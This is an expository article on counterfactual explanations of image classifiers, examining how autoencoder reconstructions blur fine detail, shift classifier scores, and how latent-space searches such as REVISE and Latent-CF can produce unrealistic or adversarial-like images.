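# Autoencoder reconstructions and image quality in counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

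## Counterfactual images and what makes one plausible

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "cat", "tumour" or "smiling". A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input picture that the classifier puts in a different class. The edited picture is called the counterfactual image, and the class the edit aims for is the target class. A person compares the two pictures to infer what the classifier responds to. If a portrait's label changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the corners of the mouth are turned up, the classifier probably relies on the mouth. If the label also changes when only the background gets brighter, the classifier has learned something it should not have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a true and a false counterfactual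 for these two classes, each with a map of the changed pixels.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people before the idea was applied to images. In their standard example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this without knowing how the system works. The explanation should also change the input as little as possible. This requirement goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a claim about what would have happened under some condition depends on the closest possible world in which that condition holds.

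### The objective, and what it finds among pixels

Wachter and colleagues turned this into a search. Write x for the input, x′ for the edited version, f for the classifier, y′ for the target and d for some measure of distance. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · (f(x′) − y′)²

The first term keeps the edit small. The second, the classification loss, shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the target, and the weight λ sets how much this term counts. In practice, one raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Work on images usually replaces the squared difference with a different classification loss, but the objective keeps the same form. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the network's weights.

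The search returned impossible values even on small tables of numbers. In a data set of law students that records race as 0 or 1, it produced counterfactuals with a race of 0.3, −0.4 or −1.0. Restricting the variable to 0 or 1 fixed this, but no comparably simple rule identifies which grids of pixels could be photographs.

The search for a counterfactual image usually ends in an adversarial example, an input whose predicted class changes through an edit that means nothing to a person. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each one to favour the target class. When all of them change by an amount too small to see, the effects add up until the class flips. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack, does this in a single step. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based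 Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such an image often meets both demands of the objective, because the prediction changes and the distance is tiny.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network to better than 90% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then searched for a way to change an image of a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. A plain search in pixel space returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, but the network gave it a very high probability of being a 7.

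The nearest image that the classifier assigns to another class is often a poor counterfactual, and one explanation among several is that training images cover so little of pixel space. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that they fill a minute part of it, that the classifier has to extrapolate everywhere else, and that training images of different classes lie far apart. A search near a given image for a point of another class will therefore probably end where the classifier is unreliable. Freiesleben also reports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict the class but that people do not use. If that is right, the invisible noise accurately describes the classifier, but people cannot interpret it.

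### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples different things?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons to distinguish it from a counterfactual explanation. First, work on adversarial examples used distance measures that spread small changes over many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. Second, the resulting images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they did not describe a possible world.

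Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither sparsity nor possibility distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. They cite experiments in which changing one pixel was enough to mislead a network on most images, although such a minimal edit explains nothing. Adversarial images also still mislead networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can occur as real inputs. Browne and Swift consider the two formally the same and locate the difference in whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and the redness of a single pixel does not. They would accept an explanation in terms of a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps ("with more of this, the building would have been a car"), provided that researchers could establish that such units exist and mean what they seem to.

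Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that correctly labels every image that has a correct label. The search still finds counterfactuals for this classifier, and might turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, but there are no adversarial examples because the classifier makes no mistakes. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same kind of object. An adversarial example must be misclassified, judged against the label a competent person would give, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual has to be the closest input of another class and an adversarial example only has to be close.

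This reasoning is logically sound, but it settles less about images than it appears to. On Freiesleben's definitions, an imperceptibly altered 9 that a real network classifies as a 7 can be both a mistake and the closest image that the network classifies differently. A convincing 7 redrawn from the same 9 is further away in pixel distance, so strictly it is not a counterfactual but what Freiesleben calls an alternative. Most images presented as counterfactuals are alternatives in this sense. Freiesleben allows that they may still be relevant explanations, and leaves open whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples.

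Researchers still disagree about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide, and bounded the distance between their solutions. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) replaces Freiesleben's criterion with whether a person can perceive the change. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree with Browne and Swift about possible worlds, since adversarial examples also occur among realistic images, but disagree with them in arguing that a suitably built distance can distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Under all these views, the objective with an ordinary pixel distance does not exclude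 adversarial examples, so making a counterfactual image requires a better distance, a classifier trained to withstand small adversarial edits, or a model of what real images look like.

### Five properties that come apart

Validity means that the classifier assigns the edited image to the target class, and the flip rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Proximity is how little the edited image differs from the input. Plausibility is how likely the image is under the distribution of real images of the target class, and realism is whether it looks real to a human viewer. Faithfulness is whether the image shows what the classifier has learned rather than what another model supplied.

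Authors often treat plausibility and realism as the same property. Oueslati and colleagues ask for changes that are plausible from a human perspective, then interpret this technically as closeness to the data. But an image can have either property without the other, and the same is true of any two of the five properties. For example, a post office's scanner might smear many digits, and its training set might have a printed bar in the corner of most 7s, left there by one batch of forms. The input is a 9 and the target class is 7. Each of these invented images has exactly one of the five properties.

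| Image | What it has | Why the rest fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grey static that the classifier happens to label 7 | Validity | It resembles neither the 9 nor any digit, and it contains nothing that the classifier learned about 7s |
| The original 9 under a faint but visible checkerboard, still labelled 9 | Proximity | The class has not changed, no scan looks like this, and nothing in it concerns 7s |
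| A smeared 7 without the bar, typical of this scanner, which the classifier labels 1 | Plausibility | Viewers take the smear for a fake, the strokes are far from those of the 9, and the feature that the classifier relies on is missing |
| A crisp handwritten 4, labelled 4 | Realism | It is the wrong digit for every other purpose |
| The corner bar beside a heavy upright stroke, which the classifier labels 1 | Faithfulness | The bar really does count towards 7 in this classifier, but the stroke outweighs it, and no real 7 looks like this |

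Actual counterfactuals can meet some criteria and fail others. The altered 9 in the MNIST demonstration is valid, very close to the input and realistic as a picture of a 9, but it is not a plausible 7. Measuring distance alone cannot reveal this problem. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that simple distance measures can rate tiny adversarial-like edits above realistic ones, because a realistic edit has to change more pixels.

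Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility formally. If y′ is the target class, a plausible counterfactual satisfies

x′ ~ p(x | y′)

which reads: x′ is a draw from the true distribution of images x, given that the class is y′. One cannot inspect a single image and see what it was a draw from, so in use the condition becomes one of degree, and x′ should be a likely draw. The part after the bar does a good deal of work. An imperceptibly altered 9 may still be a likely image of a digit in general, and a test of p(x) alone could let it through. As a draw from the 7s it is extremely unlikely.

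The true distribution p(x | y′) is unknown for real photographs, so researchers measure plausibility against a model of it. The benchmark *CEL* (2026), for example, scores plausibility by the log-likelihood of the counterfactual under a separately trained density model. Such a score depends on the density model as well as on the image.

A plausible counterfactual can still be unfaithful to the classifier. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), an edit can keep the image realistic and flip the class while exploiting a local quirk that reveals little about the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) therefore sets three conditions. The counterfactual should be realistic, the images right around it should also receive the target class, and the edit should point straight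 across the classifier's local boundary between the classes.

### Autoencoders and the hope placed in decoding

The most popular way to supply the missing knowledge of real images has been to generate the counterfactual image with a second network. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder network rebuilds an image from the code. The space of possible codes is called the latent space, and it might have 20 dimensions where the image has thousands. The image decoded from an unchanged code is the reconstruction, and its difference from the input is the reconstruction error.

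A plain autoencoder may scatter its codes anywhere, with gaps between them that decode to nothing recognisable. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds a term against this. Its encoder returns a small cloud of codes for each image, with a mean μ and a spread σ in every dimension. Training draws a code z from the cloud, decodes it and minimises

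E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how improbable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over codes from the image's cloud. In the second term, q(z | x) is that cloud and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution around the origin, the same for all images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(z | x) departs from p(z). For Gaussian clouds it is half the sum, over dimensions, of μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ². It is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 in every dimension, and it grows when the encoder places the cloud far from the origin or makes it too narrow. The reconstruction term favours distinct, precise codes, while the KL term favours overlapping codes near the origin. Training balances the two, so points between two codes usually decode to something like an image.

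For counterfactuals, this looked like the missing constraint. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) studied credit decisions in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They wanted the smallest change that improves the outcome while keeping p(x) above some threshold, so that clients would not get advice that people in similar circumstances cannot follow. Since p(x) is unknown, their method, REVISE, searches over the codes of a variational autoencoder and decodes the result. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) apply the same idea to images in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, where they attack the code and let the decoder produce the pixels. Changing one number in a code changes many pixels together, in combinations that the decoder learned from real images, so a code of 20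 numbers leaves little room for the independent pixel changes that make up adversarial noise. In the MNIST demonstration, REVISE produced the most convincing 7 of the three methods that Altmeyer and colleagues compared.

### The data manifold and the generator's range

This hope rests on the assumption that real images lie near a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the data manifold. The range of a decoder, or of any other generator g that turns codes into images, is the set of all images it can output, written g(Z) for a latent space Z. A decoded counterfactual always lies in this range, but it may not lie near the data manifold.

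The literature often blurs the distinction between the data manifold and the generator's range, g(Z). Joshi and colleagues do distinguish them, describing a manifold that a generative model approximates. Zaher and colleagues note that g(Z) itself is often called the "data manifold", but then describe searches in latent space that leave the manifold. This is impossible under that definition, because every decoded image lies in g(Z). Their criticism makes sense only if "manifold" means the manifold of real data and g(Z) differs from it.

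The decoder's range need not match the data manifold. An engineer sets the dimension of the range by choosing the length of the code, and the decoder accepts any code, including codes far from those of all training images. So the range contains outputs that are not real data. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, REVISE proposed that one credit client have a highest bill over the past six months of about 1,549 and a most recent bill of about 2,060, which cannot both be true. For brain scans, *ACAT* (2023) reports that an earlier method, which takes a gradient step in latent space and decodes the result, does not always keep its samples on the data manifold and may return an image considerably different from the original.

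The manifold also contains real images that the decoder cannot output. Encoding and decoding such an image changes it even without any edit, often making it softer and removing fine detail. Anyone who compares the result with the original will therefore see differences that have nothing to do with the classifier.

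## What encoding and decoding removes from an image

The reconstruction x̂ of an input x usually keeps its layout and colours but can lose thin lines, small lettering, or the grain of skin and tissue. The size of the code, the loss function and the variational penalty all contribute to this loss of detail.

### Why fine detail goes first

The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Pictures that differ only in small details end up with nearly the same code. A single real number could in principle index any quantity of images, but a smooth network cannot use its code that precisely. Storing more numbers at each position helps. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, *Improving Reconstruction of Representation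 Autoencoder* (2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.65 decibels for this autoencoder and 31.01 for that of FLUX, a newer generator, which has sixteen numbers at each position. The ratio is a logarithmic measure of squared error, and the gap corresponds to about 3.4 times less error for FLUX. The two autoencoders were also trained differently, so the larger code may not account for all of the improvement.

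When many images fit the same code, the decoder can return only one, and the loss function determines which. Squared error can favor a blurred image over a sharp one. For example, suppose a bright line one pixel wide is equally likely to lie at any of ten positions, and the code does not record which. In a single row of pixels across those positions, the line has a value of 1 and the background 0. A smear of 0.1 at every position is off by 0.9 at the line and by 0.1 at the other nine positions, so its squared error is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. Returning no line gives an error of 1.0. A sharp line at one position is right one time in ten. Otherwise it misses the real line and adds a false one, for an error of 2, so its average error is 1.8.

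| What the decoder returns | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A smear of 0.1 at every position | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| No line | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A sharp line at one position | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Blurring the line gives the lowest expected squared error because the average of the possible images always minimises it. But erasing the line adds only 0.1 to the error, which is almost nothing in a loss summed over thousands of pixels. With a hundred possible positions, the best blur would have an error of 0.99, only 0.01 less than erasing the line. Some autoencoders use absolute error instead, which is lowest when the line is left out altogether.

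The KL term can keep the line's position out of the code even when the code has room for it. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals* (Vercheval and Pižurica, 2021) gives a loss in which the squared error of each pixel is divided by 2s², where s² is the variance the model assumes for that pixel. A code that records one of ten equally likely positions exactly adds at least ln 10, or about 2.3, to the KL term on average. It also removes the smear's squared error of 0.9 in each row of pixels that the line crosses, which lowers the loss by 0.45 per row when s = 1. Recording the position exactly therefore reduces the total loss only if the line crosses six rows or more. This threshold depends on s and on β, an extra weight that many models put on the KL term. Recording the position adds the same amount to the KL term however few pixels it improves, so small features are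 lost first.

Measurements fit this account. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) found that a variational autoencoder used 16 of its 64 code dimensions on MNIST and three on Frey Faces, a set of small grey portraits. A plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, could reach a lower reconstruction error. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), a variational autoencoder meant to represent clean, sharp images reconstructed them at 27.59 decibels and heavily blurred versions at 37.01, with nearly nine times less squared error. None of the other three autoencoders tested improved substantially under blur, although blurred images are easier for any model to reconstruct.

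Many recent autoencoders add an adversarial loss. A second network learns to tell decoded images from real ones, and training penalises the decoder for images that this network identifies as decoded. No real image contains the smear, so the adversarial loss favours a sharp line, even though the line will be in the wrong place nine times out of ten. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) shows both kinds of error from the same autoencoder. One way of choosing the code produced sharp but partly wrong detail in the letters of a sign and in a knitted fabric, while another kept the structure but smoothed the fine texture.

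Text and faces make such errors measurable. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a text-recognition program on reconstructions, using only words that the program had read correctly in the originals, so that a misreading would suggest an error by the autoencoder. They used a face-recognition network to compare reconstructed faces with the originals. Current autoencoders still reproduced text and faces poorly, especially small ones, and the usual measures of reconstruction quality did not reflect this. Newer designs lose less. *InsightTok* (2026) reports text accuracy 28.89 percentage points above the next best method at the same compression. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports accuracy on small text 16.93 points above that of the FLUX autoencoder, and an increase in the similarity of small faces from 0.53 to 0.65, where an unchanged face scores 1.

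### Telling the reconstruction apart from the edit

If f is the classifier's score for the original class and x′ the counterfactual, the change that a viewer is asked to interpret has two parts:

f(x′) − f(x) = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x′) − f(x̂)]

The first bracket is the effect of encoding and decoding, and the second is the effect of the edit. Suppose a classifier scores a chest X-ray at 0.80 for fluid in the lungs, the reconstruction at 0.55, and the finished counterfactual at 0.10. The reconstruction accounts for 0.25 of the 0.70 drop, more than a third, and the edit accounts for the other 0.45.

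A difference map, which marks the pixels that changed, mixes the two in the same way when it compares the counterfactual with the original:

x′ − x = (x̂ − x) + (x′ − x̂)

Suppose that the X-ray shows a thin bright line near the edge of the lung and a faint haze below it. The line has a brightness of 1 in the original and 0.1 in both decoded images. The haze has a brightness of 0.5 in the original and in the reconstruction, and the edit lowers it to 0.4. A map comparing the edited image with the original shows a change of −0.9 at the line and −0.1 in the haze. Encoding and decoding dimmed the line, but a reader would probably think the search removed it. The map also marks the edges of the ribs and the lettering in the corner of the film, which the decoder softened and the classifier may well ignore. Losing the line may have caused the first drop of 0.25, but the map doesn't distinguish the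 line from the ribs. A map comparing the edited image with the reconstruction shows only the change in the haze.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the reconstruction had scored 0.90, the edit would have lowered the score by 0.80, more than the total change. If it had scored 0.45, with a threshold of 0.5, the class would have flipped without any edit. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and Barr, 2020) describes a simple method that starts from the image's code and moves through latent space until the target class reaches the desired probability. If an image's reconstruction already met that condition, the method would stop immediately and return a valid counterfactual that shows only the autoencoder's effect on the image.

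The split is also limited because the second bracket measures the edit's effect only on the softened image. A classifier does not simply add up separate pieces of evidence, so dimming the haze might have changed the score much less if the bright line had still been there.

### How far a reconstruction moves a classifier

The most direct measurement keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the image. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (Bertrand and Cardei, 2026) did this with 520 test images of breast lesions and two autoencoders. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, changed by at most 0.005. But 10% to 16% of the predictions flipped, and the estimated probability of malignancy moved by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. Maps of the image regions the classifier relied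 on also shifted, with a structural similarity between 0.59 and 0.76, where 1 means identical.

Bertrand and Cardei attach little weight to the flips because they fall on borderline cases and leave the ranking of patients intact. That is reasonable for a screening system, but a counterfactual explains the score of one image, which can change even when the ranking across 520 others is stable. Individual scores can change substantially while the AUC barely changes. Bertrand and Cardei also passed the images through a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it. At the gentlest setting, the AUC changed by only 0.004, while more than a quarter of the predictions flipped and the average probability moved by 0.18.

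Reconstruction was easier for these autoencoders than for most. A skip connection carried detail past the code, and the decoder also received the lesion's class as an input, which may itself have helped to preserve the prediction. On the other hand, the classifiers were weak, with an accuracy of 73% on masses and 56% on calcifications, so many cases were probably near the decision boundary already. The autoencoder design and the weak classifiers both make it hard to apply the exact figures to other systems.

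Accuracy fell further under heavy compression. In *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025) sorted microscope images into nine tissue types. Accuracy was 96.31% on the originals and ranged from 95.99% down to 89.23% on reconstructions, depending on the autoencoder. They used ten-fold cross-validation and apparently trained the classifiers on the reconstructions too, so a classifier not trained on reconstructions might do worse.

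*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reversed the experiment by training classifiers on reconstructed ImageNet pictures and testing them on real ones. Accuracy dropped from 73.0% to about 70%. It dropped from 51.6% to about 37% when the classifiers could use only fine detail, but by less than two points when they could use only coarse structure. The FLUX autoencoder did no better on fine detail than the autoencoders of two Stable Diffusion versions, even though it has a wider code and much lower pixel error. Encoding and decoding therefore seem most likely to affect counterfactuals when the classifier depends on texture.

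### Comparing with the reconstruction, or restoring what it lost

The simplest remedy is to compare the counterfactual with x̂ instead of x, both in the scores and in the difference map. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) avoids comparing real images with generated ones by generating the "originals" as well as the counterfactuals and running the classifier on both. But such a comparison explains the classifier's response to a generated image. In the X-ray case, it explains a score of 0.55, while the patient's actual film scored 0.80. The bright line is missing from both decoded images, so the comparison cannot show that the line mattered.

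The same baseline is useful for whole sets of images. Vercheval and Pižurica used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets and is lower when the sets are more similar. Measured against other portraits from the test data, their counterfactuals scored 66.0 and the unedited reconstructions scored 48.1, so the edit alone does not explain the 66.0. The two scores do not fully separate the effect of the edit from that of encoding and decoding. Two finite sets of real photographs also have a FID above zero, and the method discards some fine detail when it makes the edit, so that loss counts towards the 66.0.

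Another remedy adds the residual x − x̂, the part that the decoder failed to reproduce, back to the counterfactual:

x″ = x′ + (x − x̂) = x + (x′ − x̂)

The result is the original photograph with only the edit applied. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, give a refined version for variational autoencoders whose decoder returns a mean m and a spread s for every pixel. If m* and s* are the values after the edit, the counterfactual is

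x* = m* + (s*/s) · (x − m)

This rescales the residual where the edit changes the spread, and is otherwise the same operation.

Adding the residual works well where the edit leaves the image unchanged, but it can undo the edit elsewhere. If the line in the earlier row of ten positions is at the third position, the reconstruction is 0.1 everywhere, so the residual is +0.9 at the third position and −0.1 at the rest. If the edit removes the smear completely, the decoder returns zeros. Adding the residual then restores the line at nine-tenths of its brightness, with a slightly dark strip on either side. Likewise, an edit that moves a feature leaves a trace of it at the old position. The classifier never scored this combined image during the search and may assign it to the original class again, so the combined image needs its own validity check.

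### Training the decoder to keep what the classifier uses

One can also change the autoencoder's training, for instance by adding a penalty on the difference between f(x̂) and f(x). Pixel error alone is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction keeps the information needed for classification. *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (2026) trained variational autoencoders on a pixel loss and then classified images from their compressed representations. Accuracy peaked at around 30 bits and declined as more bits were allowed.

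Yellapragada and colleagues tested a closely related penalty. They kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the decoder, adding a term that pulls the features of x̂ towards those of x. The features came from UNI, a large network trained on pathology images. In the table, feature similarity is 1 for identical features, and the pixel measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels.

| Autoencoder | Accuracy before → after | Feature similarity | Pixel measure |
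|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.36% → 95.73% | 0.837 → 0.932 | 22.55 → 22.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 95.99% → 96.41% | 0.959 → 0.978 | 28.25 → 27.42 |
| DC-AE, the most compressed | 89.23% → 94.65% | 0.733 → 0.906 | 20.82 → 21.03 |

Most of the lost accuracy came back, although the pixel measure barely changed overall and got worse for Stable Diffusion 3. The encoder had not changed, so the codes must have contained useful information that the original decoders did not render.

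For counterfactuals, the main risk is that the decoder could satisfy the penalty without preserving the evidence in the original image. Many different images share the same score, so the decoder could reproduce f(x) with a faint pattern like that of an adversarial example, or with different evidence. Bertrand and Cardei suggest training the reconstructor to preserve the classifier's attention maps as well, which would constrain it more tightly. With or without this addition, the autoencoder becomes specific to one classifier, so anyone comparing two classifiers would have to train two decoders.

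### The null-edit test

A direct way to find out what an autoencoder does to images is to run the whole editing procedure with nothing to edit. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive this test from an axiom of causal reasoning called composition: setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing else. If F is the editing procedure, a the image's present attributes and d a distance, they measure

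composition⁽ᵐ⁾ = d(x, F⁽ᵐ⁾(x, a, a))

where m is the number of times the procedure runs on its own output. With m = 1 this is the reconstruction error. Larger values exaggerate the model's habitual faults and make them easier to identify.

Melistas and colleagues used the test to compare models that change an attribute, such as a person's age or brain volume, and propagate the change through a causal graph. These models also encode, change and decode images, though they do not explain classifiers. They compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical VAE (HVAE) with layers of codes from coarse to fine, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) with an added encoder. The figures below are LPIPS distances after one null edit and after ten. LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained network, and lower values are better.

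| Images | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered MNIST digits | 0.026 → 0.075 | 0.006 → 0.024 | 0.049 → 0.184 |
| CelebA portraits, simpler graph | 0.295 → 0.424 | 0.063 → 0.200 | 0.290 → 0.462 |
| ADNI brain scans | 0.306 → 0.384 | 0.101 → 0.156 | 0.268 → 0.323 |

The HVAE did best throughout, though it smoothed the texture of the brain scans. The VAE progressively blurred the portraits, while the GAN kept them sharp but altered the faces and backgrounds. On the brain scans, the VAE preserved the structure but blurred it heavily, and the GAN returned crisp images with distorted grey and white matter. The GAN scored better than the VAE on LPIPS for these scans, but its average absolute pixel difference was worse, at 24.3 compared with 18.9 for the VAE. For a radiologist, a misplaced boundary may be a worse error than blur.

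Pixel distance is no more reliable as a general measure. On the same portraits, the GAN ranked first by pixel distance after one null edit, and the VAE's images scored as closer to the originals after ten rounds of blurring than after one. Melistas and colleagues conclude that pixel distance is uninformative for natural images. For a counterfactual explanation, the natural measure to add is the change in the classifier's score, |f(x̂) − f(x)|, which is the absolute value of the first bracket in the split.

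A model that adds the residual back will also pass the null-edit test with any decoder, even one that always returns plain grey, because the unedited result is x̂ + (x − x̂) = x. The formula that Melistas and colleagues give, taken literally, also returns x, but their measured distances are well above zero, so the models apparently did not carry the full residual through the test. The test gives information about the decoder only if the residual is left out. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter version that compares different sequences of edits that should end at the same image.

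A model that ignores every edit passes most easily. The HVAE initially ignored the requested attributes on the portraits, and Melistas and colleagues had to fine-tune it using classifiers before it responded. They suggest that this extra step is why the model failed at 256 by 256 pixels. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that a larger β can also make a model respond, because training then concentrates less on reconstruction.

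Vercheval and Pižurica measured how much preserving an image's detail can interfere with changing the classifier's decision. In their hierarchical model, the fine layers of the code hold so much of the original image that a change in the coarse layers hardly shows. With the fine layers at full influence, only 13.9% of the edits changed the classifier's decision. As they reduced that influence, the share rose to 71.4%, then 96.1%, then 100%, but the images lost more and more of the detail that the fine layers had supplied.

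## How a search in latent space leaves the real data

Passing an image through an autoencoder removes detail, and editing its latent code then adds more errors. The search for an edit follows the classifier's gradient from one code to the next, and nothing in the usual objective keeps those codes, or the images they decode to, close to real ones.

### The search in REVISE and Latent-CF

REVISE and Latent-CF use the same simple procedure. Here, e is the encoder, g is the decoder, f is the classifier, y′ is the target class and ℓ is the classification loss.

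1. Encode the input x to get a starting code, z = e(x).
2. Decode z and run the classifier on the image g(z).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier assigns g(z) to the target class, then return g(z) as the counterfactual.

The decoder's Jacobian, J(z), lists how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classification loss is

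∇_z ℓ = J(z)ᵀ ∇_x ℓ

The factor ∇_x ℓ is the same gradient as in a pixel search. Multiplying it by the Jacobian filters out most of the noise that the decoder cannot produce, but the search still moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which may not lead towards real images of the target class.

The two methods make different assumptions about distance. REVISE minimises

ℓ(f(g(z)), y′) + λ · c(x, g(z))

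where c is a distance between images, such as the sum of absolute pixel differences. This assumes that pixel distance indicates how similar two images are, and that small steps in the code make small, sensible changes to the image. The penalty compares the decoded image with the original and not with its reconstruction, so part of each step may go into repairing the reconstruction error. The objective has no term for the threshold on p(x) that Joshi and colleagues wanted, so they rely on the decoder to enforce it.

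Latent-CF has no distance term. It relies on its starting point and on stopping early, at a target probability of 0.5 in the main experiments. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on 4s and 9s from MNIST, where it changed 29.7% of the pixels, compared with 96.9% for a plain pixel search. Its images also scored higher for resembling the data (0.133 against 0.105). But a pixel search with a better distance reached 0.131, and the score is weak evidence. It averages how common each pixel's brightness is at that position in the target class, so a tangle of strokes can score well if each pixel's brightness is common at its position. Stopping at 0.5 also selects images that the classifier rates as equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and few real digits are that ambiguous.

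Joshi and colleagues tried REVISE on portraits as well as tables of numbers, although later work, including that of Zaher and colleagues, describes it as a method for tables. They trained two classifiers to recognise hair colour, one using only black-haired men and blond women. When REVISE changed the hair colour for that classifier, the edits also changed the prediction of a separate gender classifier much more often than they did for the other classifier. The search can therefore expose a real bias, at least when the bias is this strong.

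### Codes that no training image produces

In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) ran REVISE on MNIST with latent codes of 16 numbers. In one attempt to turn a 5 into a 1, the classifier's probability for a 1 reached at least 0.99, but the resulting symbol was not a digit. Such classifiers averaged about 99% accuracy, and this one had also had adversarial training, which should make it harder to fool.

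To find out why this happens, Theobald and colleagues took the codes z₁ and z₂ of two real digits from different classes and followed the straight line between them:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂

The target probability that 50 classifiers gave to images decoded from points along the line stayed near 0, rose steeply and then stayed near 1.

Their explanation, like Freiesleben's, starts with the wide gap of unrealistic images between classes in pixel space. A classifier can place its boundary anywhere in this gap, and the loss favours a sharp transition. In the autoencoder's latent space, real digits take up most of the room and the gap is only a thin layer, so malformed images have codes right next to those of good ones. Suppose the images on the line are good 5s up to t = 0.45 and good 1s from t = 0.55, and the classifier's boundary is at t = 0.47. The search stops just past 0.47 with an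 image that is neither digit, because the target probability is already close to 1 and moving further would barely raise it.

A search can also leave the real data altogether. Theobald and colleagues repeated the experiment with codes of two numbers, which they could plot. REVISE ended far from the real 1s, and the classifier remained confident well beyond the test digits.

The KL term of a variational autoencoder doesn't prevent this, because it applies during training, not during the search. Adding a penalty of ½‖z‖² to the search, which equals −log p(z) up to a constant, would stop codes from drifting far from the origin but would not keep them out of the gap. If two codes are equally far from the origin, the point halfway between them is closer to it than either, so the penalty would favour the halfway point.

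Searching against the average loss of 50 classifiers also helped little. Their boundaries all fall within the same thin layer, so averaging smooths the transition only slightly. In an attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, this search spent more than 200 steps near a local optimum and still returned an unrealistic image.

*Clarity* addresses this by training the classifiers on latent codes instead of images. The target probability then rises gradually between classes, and with an ensemble of such classifiers the 5 became a recognisable 1. Accuracy fell to 96%, which may be acceptable, but the counterfactual explains the new classifiers, and Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot inspect an existing one. On portraits, the method's results were broadly similar to those of REVISE, though REVISE sometimes changed the person's face or added makeup. The researchers call these results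 preliminary because the autoencoder blurred the portraits.

### Adversarial examples among ordinary codes

A search that stays within the latent codes of realistic images can still fail, because classifiers make mistakes on realistic images too, and a search for the nearest change of class tends to find those mistakes. For example, the predicted class may change from "cat" to "dog" while the picture still looks convincingly like a cat.

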